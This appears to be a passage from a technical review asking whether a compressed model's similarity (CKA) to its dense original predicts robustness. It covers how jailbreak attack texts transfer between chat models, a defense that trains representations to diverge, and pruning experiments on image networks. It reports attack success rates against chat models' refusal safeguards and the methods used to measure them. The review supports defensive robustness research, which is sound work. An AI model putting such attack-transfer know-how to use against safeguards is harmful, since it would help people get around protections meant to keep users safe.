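Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose a more modest use for CKA, which is to choose the networks used to create test attacks. To cover a wider range of weaknesses, they recommend using at least one network similar to the target and one dissimilar to it, with suggested CKA limits of about 0.55 and 0.35 respectively. They did not test the proposal. For a compressed model, the dense model is the obvious choice for the similar network.

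*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger relationship for chat models, but only within families of related models. It measures how often attack texts optimized on one model succeed on another, and compares these success rates with the models' CKA on harmful prompts. The rank correlation was 0.91 for pairs from the same family and −0.34 for pairs from different families, where attacks transferred slightly less often between more similar models. Three other similarity measures showed the same reversal.

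Much of the 0.91 figure may come from differences between families, which would make it less relevant to a compressed copy and its dense model, since they belong to the same family. Of the 26 same-family pairs, 15 are between models derived from Mistral 7B, and their CKA scores all round to 1.00. The published attack success rates, averaged over both directions, are at least 29% for each of these 15 pairs and at most 19% for each of the other 11. If the Mistral pairs also rank highest in CKA, this split alone gives a rank correlation of about 0.73, even if CKA does not predict attack success within a family.

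The models' own vulnerability could explain the split. Attacks from every source, including unrelated models, succeeded 60% to 82% of the time on NeuralChat, a Mistral derivative, but at most 1% of the time on Llama-3 8B. Wertheizer and colleagues left out one Mistral derivative because attacks transferred from it much better than to it. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.78.

### AnchorRep trains a model to diverge

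Correlations can't show whether changing the similarity changes the robustness. Wertheizer and colleagues tested this in a September 2026 study by training a chat model to have low CKA with a second, frozen chat model (the anchor) on harmful prompts. They expected that attacks developed on other models would then stop working on it. The anchor is usually from another model family, so this differs from pushing a compressed model away from its dense original, but the reasoning about similarity is the same.

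Training adjusts a small set of added weights to minimize

loss = γ·CKA + α·L_refusal + β·L_coherency + ε·L_KL + δ·L_LM.

The CKA term compares the two models' states at the middle layer for the last prompt token. L_refusal moves the defended model's states on harmful prompts toward a direction associated with refusal. L_coherency penalizes movement away from the model's own original states, five times as heavily on harmless prompts as on harmful ones. L_KL keeps the output probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original ones, and the optional L_LM term trains the model on written refusals. The training data contained 30 harmful prompts and no attack texts.

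The main test used about 2,000 prompts with attack texts made on 20 models. For Mistral 7B, the attacks' success rate fell from 36% to 1.1%. The other four models had little room to improve, because fewer than 3% of the attacks had succeeded before the defense. Attacks aimed directly at the defended models became less successful in 21 of 25 combinations of model and attack. An attack that changes the input vectors instead of the words still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models.

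The test that varies the weight of the CKA term suggests that the term isn't responsible for these results, so they may not support the idea that divergence protects a model. In this table for Mistral, CKA is the similarity to the anchor, and the last column is the percentage-point change in how often the model refused harmless requests that sound suspicious.

| Weight of CKA term (γ) | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, attacked prompts | Transferred attacks that succeeded | Change in wrong refusals |
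|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.576 | 0.358 | 0.0% | +32.4 |
| 0.18 | 0.541 | 0.337 | 0.0% | +76.4 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.277 | 0.353 | 1.1% | +4.1 |
| 1.4 | 0.198 | 0.308 | 0.5% | +49.0 |

No transferred attack succeeded against the version trained without the CKA term, so the other terms are enough to stop these attacks. On the attacked prompts, the chosen version was about as similar to the anchor as the version without the term. The chosen weight did reduce wrong refusals, but the effect was irregular, since a small weight led to more of them than no weight.

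Wertheizer and colleagues nonetheless call the CKA term the core of the defense. They report that the term alone reduced attack success to nearly zero, but at that strength it also damaged replies to harmless prompts. A model that writes nonsense can't comply with a harmful request, so this is weak evidence that low similarity protects a working model.

Some training runs used the undefended model as its own anchor, which comes closest to making a copy diverge from its dense original. Attack success fell by 2 points in Llama-3 and by 2 to 8 points in Vicuna, depending on where the attacks came from. These runs also included the refusal term, so they don't isolate the effect of divergence, but they show that a model can be trained to move away from its original on harmful prompts and become somewhat harder to attack.

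### When the dense model is robust

The case for keeping a compressed model close to the dense model is strongest when the dense model is already robust. Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, pruned adversarially trained image networks using only ordinary images. One version trained the remaining weights to predict the correct labels. Another trained them to match the dense network's output probabilities by minimizing the KL divergence. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with three-quarters of the weights removed.

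| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, adversarially trained | 88.2% | 52.6% |
| Pruned, trained on labels | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Pruned, trained on the dense network's outputs | 88.7% | 48.3% |
| The same, with an added penalty on the hidden layers | 88.5% | 49.0% |

The copy trained on labels gained five points of clean accuracy but lost all its robustness, so anyone checking only clean accuracy would have preferred it. The copy trained to match the dense network kept over 90% of that network's accuracy under attack, although pruning used no attacked images. With 94% of the weights removed, it still scored 42.0%.

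In a further test, the researchers changed the mixture gradually by taking the version with the added penalty and also rewarding correct labels by different amounts. They used CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Weight on correct labels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.9% | 26.4% |
| 0.01 | 61.7% | 25.3% |
| 0.1 | 65.0% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 78.7% | 0.1% |

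The more the training favored the labels over the dense network's outputs, the less robust the pruned copy became. This is much better evidence than a correlation across finished models, because the experiment varied the training objective while keeping the starting network and pruning rate fixed.

But the method matches outputs, and Jian and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden layers also stayed similar. The penalty in the last row of the CIFAR-10 table makes the hidden layers depend less on the input and more on the label, but it does not use the dense network's hidden states. Li, Lei and colleagues' rebuilt BERT is the nearest equivalent for hidden states in a language model, though it was often more robust than the dense model it copied.

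In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They used CKA to compare the image part of ordinary CLIP with adversarially trained versions. The clearest difference was at the start, where the first block of the robust version resembled no layer of the ordinary one. To test which differences matter, they replaced parts of ordinary CLIP with the corresponding robust parts, starting from the input. Replacing the embedding layer, which turns patches of the image into vectors, raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%.

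Replacing later layers added little, and on a set of flower photographs unlike the training data, it lowered accuracy both on clean images and under attack. So the same network contains some differences that account for most of its robustness and others that can reduce accuracy, and an average similarity over all layers would combine the two.

The result may not carry over to text. The robust embedding layer filters out fine visual detail, where small changes to pixels have their effect, and the robust first attention block gives nearly the same output for any image. The average cosine similarity between its output for a plain white image and its outputs for 500 random images was 0.95, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. An attacker who replaces a word makes a large change to a few tokens, which a filter for small changes would not remove.

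### When divergence is a warning

Divergence from the dense model deserves attention as a possible loss of robustness under three conditions. The first is that the dense model resists the attack in question. This has to be tested by attacking the dense model with the same method, because a model can resist one attack and fail against another. Zheng and colleagues' dense BERT classifiers without adversarial training don't meet this condition, because they were already so easy to fool that diverging from them could hardly reduce robustness further. The chat version of Llama-3 that Chhabra and Khalili tested does meet it for their adversarial suffixes, which succeeded only 1% of the time.

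To reduce robustness, the divergence must also lie in directions that the task or safeguard uses. Suppose both models share a final classification layer that multiplies the hidden state by weights w. If d is the compressed model's hidden state minus the dense model's, the score changes by w·d. With w = (1, 0), a difference of (0, 3) leaves the score unchanged, while a smaller difference of (−1, 0) lowers it by 1. This simple formula does not apply to earlier layers, because later layers transform the difference. A researcher can instead replace the compressed model's value along one direction with the dense model's and check whether the lost behavior returns, using a random direction as a control. Chhabra and Khalili's repair of pruned Llama models came close to this, but it amplified the refusal direction without restoring the dense model's value.

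Finally, the adversarial gap should exceed the clean gap, and ideally also the gap after random edits of the same size. But a copy without this excess isn't necessarily safe. In the example at the start of this section, the copy without the first number has a gap of 1 both on clean text and under the weaker attack, yet only the dense model survives that attack. The copy was already missing the number it needed, but this didn't show on clean text.

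No published study of a compressed language model appears to have checked all three conditions. Chhabra and Khalili did not record hidden states on attacked prompts, Kaya did not take the matching measurement on unattacked ones, and the dense classifier that Li, Lei and colleagues copied was only moderately robust.
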